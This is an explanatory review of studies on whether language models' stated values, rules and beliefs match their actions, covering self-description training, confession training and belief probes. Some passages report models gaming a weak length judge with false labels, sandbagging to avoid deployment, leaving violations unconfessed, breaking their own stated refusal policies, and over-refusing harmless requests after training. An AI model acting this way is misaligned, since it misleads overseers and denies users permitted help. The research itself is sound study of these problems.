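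Every question has two options, so a model that guessed would match in 50% of pairs. Of the twelve models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, GPT-4 Turbo matched most often, at 76%. Llama-2-7B-Chat did no better than guessing, at 49%.

Xu and colleagues argue that training a raw text predictor to be an assistant widens the gap between what it says and what it does. They base this on a second score, which compares the probabilities a model gives the two options in each question. For Llama-3-8B, this similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after assistant training. But a model that gives both options nearly equal probabilities gets a high similarity without having any settled view. Assistant training raised agreement between the models' actual choices in three of the five models that came both with and without it, for example from 67% to 73% in Llama-3-70B.

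The researchers used pairs without a correct answer and trained each model against its own first choice. A model that had favored cooperation learned in one run to say that children should compete, and in a separate run to choose the obstacle course. Training used supervised fine-tuning, then *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. Whether the training targeted statements or actions, the targeted behavior changed readily, while the other changed much less and many of its changes went in the wrong direction. Views that a model adopted early in each phase of training carried over best.

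When training covers only a model's statements or only its actions, the other may just need examples of its own. When Xu and colleagues added newly generated situations that matched the trained views, Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 86% agreement, compared with 71% when they only repeated the original questions. Two weaker models gained 7 and 10 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a full solution requires a different model architecture, but these gains suggest that better training data could improve agreement considerably.

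### Correcting replies without training

A "deed" in this test is a multiple-choice answer about an imagined situation. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared models' stated values with their free-form advice. They collected 4,941 personal dilemmas and asked each model which of ten basic values, such as security or achievement, it would encourage when advising the person. Each model also wrote the advice in response to a separate prompt, and another model identified the values that the advice encouraged or discouraged.

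GPT-4o scored 0.451 on the measure of agreement, an F1 score averaged over "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage", while random labels would score about 0.30. When GPT-4o reasoned through four steps before giving advice, it scored 0.422. Reasoning first also lowered the scores of two small open models, but slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's. The measure probably overstates the gap, because it treats silence about a value as neutrality. For example, if a model says it would encourage benevolence but doesn't mention benevolence in its advice about a lease, the measure counts a mismatch.

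VIVALDI, the remedy in this study, uses prompts and does not change the model's parameters. One prompted model compares the values in a draft reply with the stated ones, another plans corrections, and a third rewrites the draft. On a sample of 500 dilemmas, up to two rewrites raised GPT-4o's score from 0.451 to 0.577. The same judging system guided and scored the rewrites, but people who compared the replies without knowing their source also judged the rewrites closer to the stated values in 65% of cases, excluding ties. Correcting only the reasoning had almost no effect on the score (0.432 to 0.444).

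VIVALDI doesn't change the model, so every new reply needs the same correction. It also only adjusts replies to fit the stated values, not the reverse.

### Scoring a description against conduct

Self-CTRL, a method from Pres and colleagues, changes the model itself and can alter its self-description, its conduct or both. It uses pairs of prompts. One asks for a general description, such as how the model handles weak bridges, and the other presents a particular case, such as a delivery that could cross one. The model answers them in separate contexts. A scoring function φ then gives a higher score the better the description predicts the action.

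Let *m* be the question that asks for a description, *d* the description, *x* the particular case and *y* the action. The policy gradient then has two terms:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(d\mid m)\big)\,\phi(d,y)\Big]$$

The first term makes actions that fit the description more probable, and the second makes descriptions that fit the action more probable. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Setting it to 0 gives *description training* (the paper's "explanation training"), in which the model learns to say what it already does. Setting it to 1 gives *behavior training*, in which the model learns to do what it already says. Setting it to 0.5 trains both the descriptions and the actions.

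The researchers use a version of GRPO. They sample a group of descriptions and score each against a single reference action, usually the model's most probable one. They score a group of actions against a reference description in the same way.

When training targets only a model's self-descriptions or only its conduct, a penalty keeps the other from drifting. The penalty uses saved examples of the other from the original model, and it grows as the model being trained assigns those examples lower probability.

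### Describing biased coins

Self-CTRL's first test uses a task in which φ can be exact. The researchers invented 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sequences of flips for every coin and, for only 50 of them, to also write a short program that gives the coin's probability of heads.

The researchers then applied description training to 40 of the flips-only coins. The model wrote ten candidate programs for a coin and, separately, a sequence of flips. If the sequence had *h* heads and *t* tails, a program that gave the probability of heads as *p* scored:

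$$\phi=\frac{h\log p+t\log(1-p)}{h+t}$$

For a sequence of 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated probability of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.3 scores −0.95. The stated probability that scores best is always the actual share of heads in the sequence, so a model can't do well by giving a noncommittal 0.5 for every coin. The score depends only on the flips the model wrote, not on the coin's real bias.

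To evaluate the result, the researchers compared the stated probabilities with the share of heads in the model's own flips, using a strict form of *R*²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error of the stated probabilities}}{\text{variance of the shares of heads}}$$

The error is the gap between a coin's stated probability and its share of heads, and the variance measures how much those shares differ from coin to coin. Perfect descriptions score 1. A model that gave the average share of heads for every coin would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

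On the 40 training coins, *R*² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. The remaining ten coins were held out. The model had learned to flip them, but no training had paired those flips with a description. On these ten, *R*² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while a comparison model that learned the true biases of the other 90 coins directly reached 0.62. Measured against the coins' true biases, the comparison model scored slightly higher than Self-CTRL, 0.69 to 0.63.

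The held-out result shows that the model became better at stating a pattern in its own conduct that nobody had described to it, rather than just memorizing 40 numbers. The evidence is thin, because ten coins is a small sample and the paper reports a single training run.

### Describing when to refuse

Safety rules are a harder test, because no exact formula can be used to check whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language. The mismatch is also common in stronger models. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four frontier models for their policies on 45 categories of harmful request and then tested their conduct. Models that said they would always refuse a category of request often complied. Reasoning models followed their stated rules most consistently but failed to give a clear policy for 29% of the categories.

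Pres and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 756 requests from eight broad categories, such as privacy and dangerous activity. For each category, the model had to state what it would not write, what it would write and under what conditions. To compute φ, they used the jury from the admissions example, which consists of eight copies of the original Llama model. Four jurors favor a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and four reject one. The score is the jurors' average confidence that the response complies with the rule.

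The jury's scores rose under all three kinds of training, including on hate speech and requests from children or other vulnerable people, two categories left out of training. But the jury also supplied the reward, so the researchers added tests with other judges.

In the main one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted whether the model would refuse each of them, once with the model's description and once without it. The *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the description delivered:

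$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with description}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If Gemini's accuracy rose from 70% to 85%, the NSG would be 0.5, since the description would have removed half the errors. A negative value means the description made the predictions worse.

The researchers measured safety with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model fails by complying. They measured excessive caution with 300 harmless requests from real users.

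| Measure | Original model | Description training | Mixture | Behavior training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability gain | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| HarmBench failures | 15% | smaller fall | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 1% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Description training made the descriptions far more useful. Gemini's accuracy without the description was about 73% both before and after training. By the formula, its accuracy with the description must have risen from about 71% to about 95%.

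Behavior training made the model much safer, but the model also refused one harmless request in ten. Most of the fall in its NSG to −0.29 came from a rise in Gemini's accuracy without the description, from 73.0% to 78.5%, rather than from worse descriptions. With the description, Gemini's accuracy was about 72%, much the same as for the original model. Pres and colleagues explain that the original rules were vague, so training the model to satisfy them pushed it toward generic caution, which an outsider can predict without reading any rule. They add that the model may also have failed to apply its rules to new requests.

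In their position paper, Pres and colleagues suggested that better-behaved models would be easier to explain and that models that explain themselves well would be easier to control. Behavior training only partly supports the first suggestion. The training made the model easier to predict, but the model's own descriptions misled Gemini.

### Does the stated rule help?

In another test, Gemini used a description to write new requests close to the boundary between those the model should refuse and those it should answer, with some on each side. The original model refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused under its rules. That share rose to 92% after description training, 91% after training on the mixture and 62% after behavior training.

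These figures probably make description training look better than it is, because each model was tested on requests based on its own rules. After description training, the model's rule on existential risks prohibited instructions for creating a deadly pandemic. Gemini wrote a matching request for instructions to engineer a highly contagious and lethal virus, which most chat models would refuse. After behavior training, the model's rule on privacy prohibited identification numbers, and Gemini wrote a request for a sample passport number for a made-up person. The 400 borderline requests give stronger evidence because they were the same for every model.

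Behavior training did slightly worse on this test than a simpler baseline, which used the same requests and the same kind of reinforcement learning but never showed the judge the model's stated rule. The judge was asked only whether it would itself endorse giving the response. Pres and colleagues suggest that the model already has some usable knowledge of its own standards, and that a stated rule can sometimes narrow them. The result casts doubt on how much the description contributes when only the conduct changes. Most of the gain may come from training the model to judge and improve its own responses.

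### Collapse into "be safe"

When Pres and colleagues first let the model state its principles freely, the descriptions often collapsed into general rules such as "be safe", regardless of the category. This is a degenerate solution because the model can interpret almost any response as safe.

The researchers merged 46 overlapping principles into ten distinct categories, so that one general rule would no longer fit everything, and asked for concrete, testable criteria. They chose jurors with conflicting moral views because they should disagree about a vague rule, which lowers its average score. To prevent the model from refusing everything, they rewarded it for engaging with a request unless the stated rule called for a refusal. They also continued ordinary instruction training whenever the model's conduct was changing.

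These measures removed the most general rules, but the jury still accepted rules that had little to do with the request. One user wanted a policy giving an AI assistant "ultimate control" over a software company's priorities. After description training, the model's rule for requests about human control over AI listed credit-card hacking, suicide methods and physical harm. The model wrote the policy, and all eight jurors voted that it complied, although they had been instructed to reject irrelevant rules. Readers can infer from the new rule that the model is permissive, but not whether it would hand authority to an AI, which is the subject of the category.

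The weakness comes from the question the jurors are asked. Pres and colleagues first wanted each juror to estimate how probable the response was under the rule, as the coin formula does for flips. A vague rule would then score badly, because it makes no response especially probable. But the small model's estimates varied too little to guide the training, and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good, regardless of the rule. The researchers settled for asking whether the response complied with the rule, which they describe as the method's biggest limitation.

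### Testing both sides of a rule

Even a strict grader needs test cases in which accurate and inaccurate self-descriptions predict different actions. Suppose a haulage firm tests its planner only on sound bridges, and the planner crosses every one. "I avoid weak bridges" and "I cross any bridge" both fit this behavior, so a consistency reward can't favor the accurate description. The firm also needs to test the planner on weak bridges, preferably including some close to the limit.

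Pres and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that complied with nearly every request in their data. The jurors agreed almost unanimously from the first training step, because permissive responses rarely tested the rule's prohibitions. The jury's score started high and levelled off at around 0.8, but the descriptions became little better at predicting refusals. The researchers recommend adding requests that draw out both refusal and compliance, especially near the boundary between the two, but haven't tested this.

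Self-CTRL can reward a description only for covering conduct that appears during training, so a description can score well and still omit something the model does once in ten thousand requests. The researchers also didn't test the descriptions on requests designed to trick the model, where a user would most need a reliable warning.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Predicting a refusal is different from explaining it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how much weight they give each consideration in a decision. The researchers instilled the preferences in the models themselves so that they would know the correct answers.

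They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each chose between options that differed on five attributes, with a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. An option's value was the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\text{value}(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,o_i$$

If Macbeth's weight is 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, the model should learn to pick bright condos with low ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had each model make 50 more choices per character, used these to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in separate conversations to report those weights.

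Before any training in self-description, the models' reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and about zero. Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense about what people want in a condo.

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

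The training also helped with preferences that the models already had. For 100 new characters making different kinds of decisions, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is a demanding held-out test because none of the training involved these preferences. But the weights were not random, so a model that chooses Jean Valjean's cereal by common sense could also guess the weights by common sense, without consulting anything specific to itself.

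Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning on the choices may instead have taught the models to give matching reports as a side effect. Their method also requires knowing the correct weights in advance, at least for the training examples. Self-CTRL avoids this requirement by using the model's own conduct as the standard.

### Explaining an answer from the same evidence

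A model's explanation of an answer can be checked against the words in the question that influenced that answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank for this purpose. It contains more than 85,000 answers that two small Llama models gave to multiple-choice questions, with about five explanations for each answer.

They used *feature attribution* to estimate how much each word in the question contributed to each answer and explanation. One of their two methods, LIME, blanks out words in 500 random combinations and records how the probability of the output changes. The other, layer integrated gradients (LIG), adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from a neutral baseline to the real question. If the words "sails" and "windy" matter most for the answer to a question about sails, for example,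 a consistent explanation should depend on them too.

To compare an answer with its explanation, the researchers rank the *m* words by their influence on each and calculate Spearman's correlation:

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1. If there are four words and the top two swap places, the correlation is 0.8.

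For each question, Admoni and colleagues took the explanations with the highest and lowest correlations and used DPO to train the model to prefer the first. On a set of common-sense questions, the larger model's average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206. They describe this as a 13% improvement, but most of the mismatch remained. Training the model to imitate only the highest-correlation explanations lowered the average to 0.107. The DPO gains carried over to other sets of questions. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most on the sets used for training, but fell by up to 3.6 points on the others.

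Some of the gain came from changes in the answers. After training, the smaller model's average correlation rose from 0.225 to 0.247 when it explained its own answers, but only to 0.227 when it explained the original model's answers. Although the training data contained only explanations, training also appears to have changed which words influenced the answers.

The gains didn't carry over from one attribution method to the other. Admoni and colleagues think this reflects real differences in what the methods measure, and point out that training on ranks also improved a second comparison based on the size of each word's influence. But the two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%, which is no better than two random orderings of five explanations. It is therefore unclear whether either method identifies the evidence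 behind an answer, and a model trained to match one of them may not be explaining itself any better.

### Reporting one's own misconduct

A model can also report afterward whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After answering, the model receives another message requesting a "confession", in which it lists what its answer should have achieved, assesses whether the answer achieved it, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgments.

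A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a test can keep the reward from cheating and earn more by admitting it. Like description training, OpenAI's method trains the model's statement without requiring it to justify the action. But a model writing a confession can see the answer it is reporting on, unlike a model describing itself.

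Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those with no violation. If the model broke instructions in 22% of cases, for example, it would have left one violation in five unreported. OpenAI says most of the failures to confess came from real confusion about the instructions.

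The reward model for confessions can make mistakes too, so the model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually be easier than deception. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time. The trick earns more reward. In the confession, denying the trick may also work 50% of the time, but the model can instead admit the trick and point to it in the code. If the reward model accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying.

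An experiment with a weak judge supports this argument. The model had to alternate between 12-word and 18-word sentences, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at catching violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. The argument is less reassuring when misconduct leaves no evidence that a model can easily point to, or when a judge can't verify the admission.

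Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to admit that it had failed an objective, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model learned that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After training, it more often admitted giving wrong answers without saying it did so to stay below the limit.

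Confessions also cover only what the report asks about. In many of the tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's reasoning. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may report its own misconduct more accurately than an outside observer could, because it still has access to the internal activity that produced its answer. They haven't tested whether it reports its own misconduct more accurately than another model's, so a confession could be based only on a careful reading of the transcript.

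## What lies beneath the agreement

A route planner that calls a bridge unsafe and sends trucks around it might base both outputs on one estimate of the bridge's strength. Or it might have learned two separate habits, writing "unsafe" when someone asks about the bridge and choosing another road when a delivery could cross it. A consistency reward can produce either result, because it depends only on whether the outputs match.

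A single estimate and two separate habits lead to different behavior when something changes. Suppose the planner reads that engineers have reinforced the bridge. If it has a single estimate, its warning, its route and anything else that depends on the bridge, such as an insurance quote, should all change. If it has two habits, the warning might change while the trucks keep taking the ring road. An observer who knows a shared state should be able to predict outputs that training never paired, and editing that state should change all of them together. Self-CTRL's success with coins held out of its training is some evidence of such a state, but that result involves only one kind of statement and one kind of action.

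Consistent statements do not prove that a model has a stable belief behind them. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions, in which a model is supposed to secretly pick an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Several objects usually fit the answers given so far, so a model could avoid contradicting itself without having chosen one.

### Predicting sixteen outputs from one number

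*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number could account for a model's many different outputs about the same question. Researchers infer this hidden number, called a *latent belief*, from some of the outputs and use it to predict the others.

The experiment used 500 cases in each of three domains. The language model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the model received 16 separate prompts about the same unknown. It had to estimate a likelihood in three of them, as a number, a range or a point on a five-point scale, and make a yes-or-no decision in the other 13.

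Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one prompt, the instruction was to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. Another prompt had a bet that would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. In a third, missing the disease was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A model that follows all three prompts should switch from no to yes at the same estimated chance of disease, 20%.

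Smolin and Wilder give each case a latent belief *z* between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, the probability of a "yes" is:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j=1)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z)$$

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The constant β sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and it must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. α and β fix the belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, that belief is about 25%. The model would then say yes about 80% of the time with a belief of 40%, and about 10% with a belief of 10%.

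The researchers estimated these constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction ranks in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models scored much lower, and their decisions rose only weakly and noisily with the inferred belief.

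To test transfer, they replaced the separate constants with shared ones and added the threshold τ implied by the instructions:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j=1)=\alpha+\beta\,[\mathrm{logit}(z)-\mathrm{logit}(\tau_j)]$$

When the researchers fitted this version to two of the three wordings, or two of the three domains, and tested it on the third, its predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. How strong a belief weaker models needed before saying yes also varied with the wording, and it was often stronger when the decision was a bet. For the most capable models, it barely varied.

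For the best models, the probability they stated in reply to one simple question had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers. Adding a second hidden number to the equation didn't improve the predictions.

### Why outputs can match without a shared state

Every prompt about a given patient includes the same profile. A model with one routine for reporting risk and a separate one for recommending screening could base both on the patient's age and blood pressure. The two outputs would then rise and fall together across patients, and a single latent belief would fit them well. This matters most for the strongest models, because two accurate calculations from the same facts will agree even if neither affects the other. Smolin and Wilder present their result as a claim about prediction, and accept that a skeptic could agree with all of it and still deny that the models have beliefs.

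One of their experiments removes the effect of the profile by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several passages of reasoning about the same case, without committing to a number, and then continue from each passage. The choice of passage typically accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case. Answers also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same passage than when they followed different ones. The patient was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the reasoning. But the model can reread that reasoning each time, so the answers and decisions may agree because they follow the same text.

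The study also doesn't show why concordance rises with capability. Its nine models differ in size, data and training, and it doesn't compare any of them before and after a particular stage of training. Training a model to match its stated probabilities to its screening decisions would raise the concordance between the two, whether the model had gained a shared state or a pair of matched habits. The bets and the games of Werewolf would be more informative if the training had left them out.

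### Bets that contradict forecasts

Earlier models' statements and actions often didn't even agree. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of events in 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then had the models bet at odds set by the site's forecast. A model that gives an event a 55% chance should bet on it if the site's forecast is 45%. The models bet on the side their own forecasts favored at most 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not.

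When the event was a fair coin toss, all but one of the models always picked the side with favorable odds, so most of them could bet competently. The models also bet in much the same direction whether they were told to maximize expected winnings or to bet more cautiously. Their bets therefore agreed with each other better than with their forecasts, as would be expected if betting and forecasting were separate habits.

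Unlike the forecasting prompt, the betting prompt showed the market's odds. A model could reasonably revise its forecast after seeing them, but a forecast that moved only part of the way toward the odds would still favor the same bet. The revision could still matter when the forecast was close to the odds, since a small random change would then reverse the bet.

Two other tests gave mixed results. In one, the models estimated a patient's risk of diabetes from part of the medical record, then again after seeing the rest. The second estimate typically differed from the one implied by the model's own other probabilities by about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model and about 50 for the least. In the other, the models generally defended their answers against a user's challenge more often when they were more confident in them, but Llama 3.1 8B did nearly the opposite on one set of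 factual questions. A model's accuracy or calibration only weakly predicted whether it would bet on its forecasts.

These results conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they seem to. A model that always accepts bets only at better odds than it should will often bet against its forecasts, and Pal and colleagues count each such bet as inconsistent. The same model counts as predictable under Smolin and Wilder's main equation, which gives each decision its own threshold. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are also newer than those Pal and colleagues tested.

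### Separating a wrong belief from a wrong choice

A planner may choose badly because it is unsure about the bridge or because it ignores what it believes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, divide the cost of a choice accordingly. Let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* when the world is in state *s*, and let 𝔼 be the average over states, weighted by how likely the agent takes each one to be. The expected regret of an action is the sum of two parts:

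$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[V(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}[V(s,a)]$$

$$I=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}V(s,a')\big]-\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[V(s,a')]$$

*R* is the *belief-action gap*, the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its belief. *I* is the *value of perfect information*, the value it would gain by learning the true state before choosing.

Suppose a planner is 70% sure that a bridge is sound.

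| Route | Value if sound (70%) | Value if weak (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Ring road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A planner that knew the bridge's condition would cross it when it was sound and take the ring road otherwise, for an expected value of 8.8. If the actual planner takes the ring road, its expected regret is 8.8 − 6 = 2.8. Of that, 7 − 6 = 1 is the belief-action gap, and the remaining 1.8 is the value of perfect information. If it takes the bridge, the gap is zero and its expected regret is 1.8.

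Okcu and colleagues applied this to 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers compared the move it chose when forced to answer immediately with the one it chose after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
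| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs were also less certain. Greater uncertainty can shrink the gap by itself. If the planner in the example becomes only 60% sure that the bridge is sound, both routes have an expected value of 6. The gap for taking the ring road then falls from 1 to 0, even though the planner's choice is the same. The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where the researchers' estimates identified the correct state both before and after reasoning, but uncertainty rose in those decisions too.

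The values are a further weakness, because Okcu and colleagues inferred them from the model's own moves. They assumed that the model usually moves toward states it values, and chose the values that best explained its moves. If a planner avoids a bridge out of habit, this method will assign a high value to the ring road and make the habit look like a sensible preference. The fit was also poor. On states left out of the fitting, the inferred values predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four possible moves. Stating the payoffs in the prompt avoids this problem, as long as the model accepts them.

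### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced it to pick a move, to see when its choice formed. The preferred move stopped changing a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, the forced choice had almost always stopped changing before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

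The researchers also asked the model about its surroundings at some of these points, such as whether a wall was to its left. If a shared belief controlled both the reports and the moves, one might expect changes of move to come with corrected reports. Of 682 changes of move, only 14 came with a change in the correctness of any of the six reports. But the reports were mostly correct throughout, so there was little to correct, and a change in confidence could have affected the move without changing an answer. In three cases, the model walked into a wall that it correctly reported when asked separately.

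### Reading a state and editing it

The beliefs in these calculations came from *probes*, small programs that learn to read a property, such as the agent's position, from a language model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The grid is in the prompt, so the activity could carry the door's status even if that status didn't affect the model's choice of move.

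When a probe fails, the reason is also ambiguous. The probes' accuracy at identifying whether the door was open fell from 100% before reasoning to 88.6% after it, and their accuracy at identifying the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The model's estimate of its position may have become less certain, or the information may have moved to a part of the model's activity that the probe didn't read.

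Editing a model's activity is a more direct test of whether the model uses a state. Okcu and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by editing its activity over the last twelve tokens of reasoning. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with another move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activity over those tokens with activity from a different decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

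Editing the text worked much better. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and switched in 62.5% of cases if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases. Much of the agreement between a rationale and an action may therefore depend on the written text, which would be missing if the model described its behavior in a separate conversation.

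The internal edits may have been too narrow, so their weak effect doesn't prove that the model lacks a usable internal state. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) also found in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* that editing one token in one layer had no effect. Their edits worked only when they covered 33 tokens and eight layers.

Two versions of Gemma-2 9B recommended flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. One had learned to imitate a program that draws the best possible inferences from those choices, and the other had learned from the flights the user actually wanted. Probes could read the user's preferences from both, though more accurately from the first.

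The researchers then inserted the activity associated with a different preference, such as a strong liking for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. Averaged over both kinds of case, the imitator scored 0.77 and the other version 0.52, close to chance. That version held information about the user that hardly affected its recommendations. Even in the imitator, the preference could still be read from later layers where editing it had no effect.

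This is good evidence that training can make a model act on an internal state. But the training rewarded good recommendations, not agreement, and Tsvilodub and colleagues measured only what the models recommended. Testing for a shared state would also require checking whether the same edit changed what the model said about the user in another conversation.

### Before and after training

No published study appears to have applied either Smolin and Wilder's method or Okcu and colleagues' to the same model before and after training for agreement. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on tasks with known probabilities and stated costs, so they didn't have to infer what the model valued. The model estimated the chance of an outcome and made a decision that depended on it, such as whether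 to issue a hail warning.

One of the four training methods rewarded the model for stating an accurate probability, and then for choosing the best action given that probability. Suppose the model gives hail a 30% chance, and the loss is 2 for a false alarm and 8 for missed hail. Warning has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and not warning has an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The model gets the full reward of 1 if it warns. If it doesn't, it gets 1 minus the extra expected loss divided by the largest possible loss, or 1 − (2.4 − 1.4)/8 = 0.875.

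The other methods rewarded only accurate probabilities, only good decisions, or both in separate examples. The researchers then asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the model couldn't copy its stated belief. The table shows the change in agreement in percentage points.

| Training reward | Synthetic data | Weather | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | +9.5 | −16.4 | −3.8 |
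| Good decisions | +6.3 | −11.9 | +17.7 |
| Both, in separate examples | +17.0 | −0.2 | +15.5 |
| Accurate probabilities and acting on them | +15.6 | −32.9 | −2.5 |

Rewarding the model for acting on its stated probability raised agreement on one task, lowered it sharply on another and made no clear difference on the third. On the weather task, training made the stated probabilities much more accurate, but the model's decisions hardly improved when it made them in separate conversations, where it could not see those probabilities.

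Rewarding accurate probabilities and good decisions separately did at least as well on every task, though it never rewarded agreement between the two. Two outputs that both become more accurate will tend to agree more, with or without a shared state. On the weather task, rewarding only decisions greatly improved the decisions but reduced their agreement with the stated probabilities, which suggests that the model learned to decide well without using the probability it would have stated. Sun and colleagues found broadly similar effects in a Llama model.

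In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a much larger change within a single conversation. Their agents search for a hidden answer, such as which of four cups covers an object. Before each action, the agent writes which answers are still possible, for example "cups 2, 4". During training, a simulator calculates which answers the evidence allows and rewards the agent for looking further while several remain and for answering once the evidence is sufficient. The reward never depends on what the agent writes about the possibilities.

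When the evidence was insufficient and the agent had listed several possible answers, it still gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of turns before training, depending on the model and the test, and on 0.1% to 2.2% after training. Training did not consistently make the lists more accurate.

The trained agents seem to have learned to act on their lists, including the wrong ones, rather than merely becoming reluctant to answer. Reluctance would also make them contradict their lists less often, but on one set of unfamiliar puzzles, between 84% and 90% of their answers still came too early, often after a list that wrongly named a single possibility. An agent could be reading the list, which comes just before the action in the same text, and following it. It could also decide to answer before writing the list, and then list only one possibility. Changing the list and observing the next action would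 help to separate these explanations.

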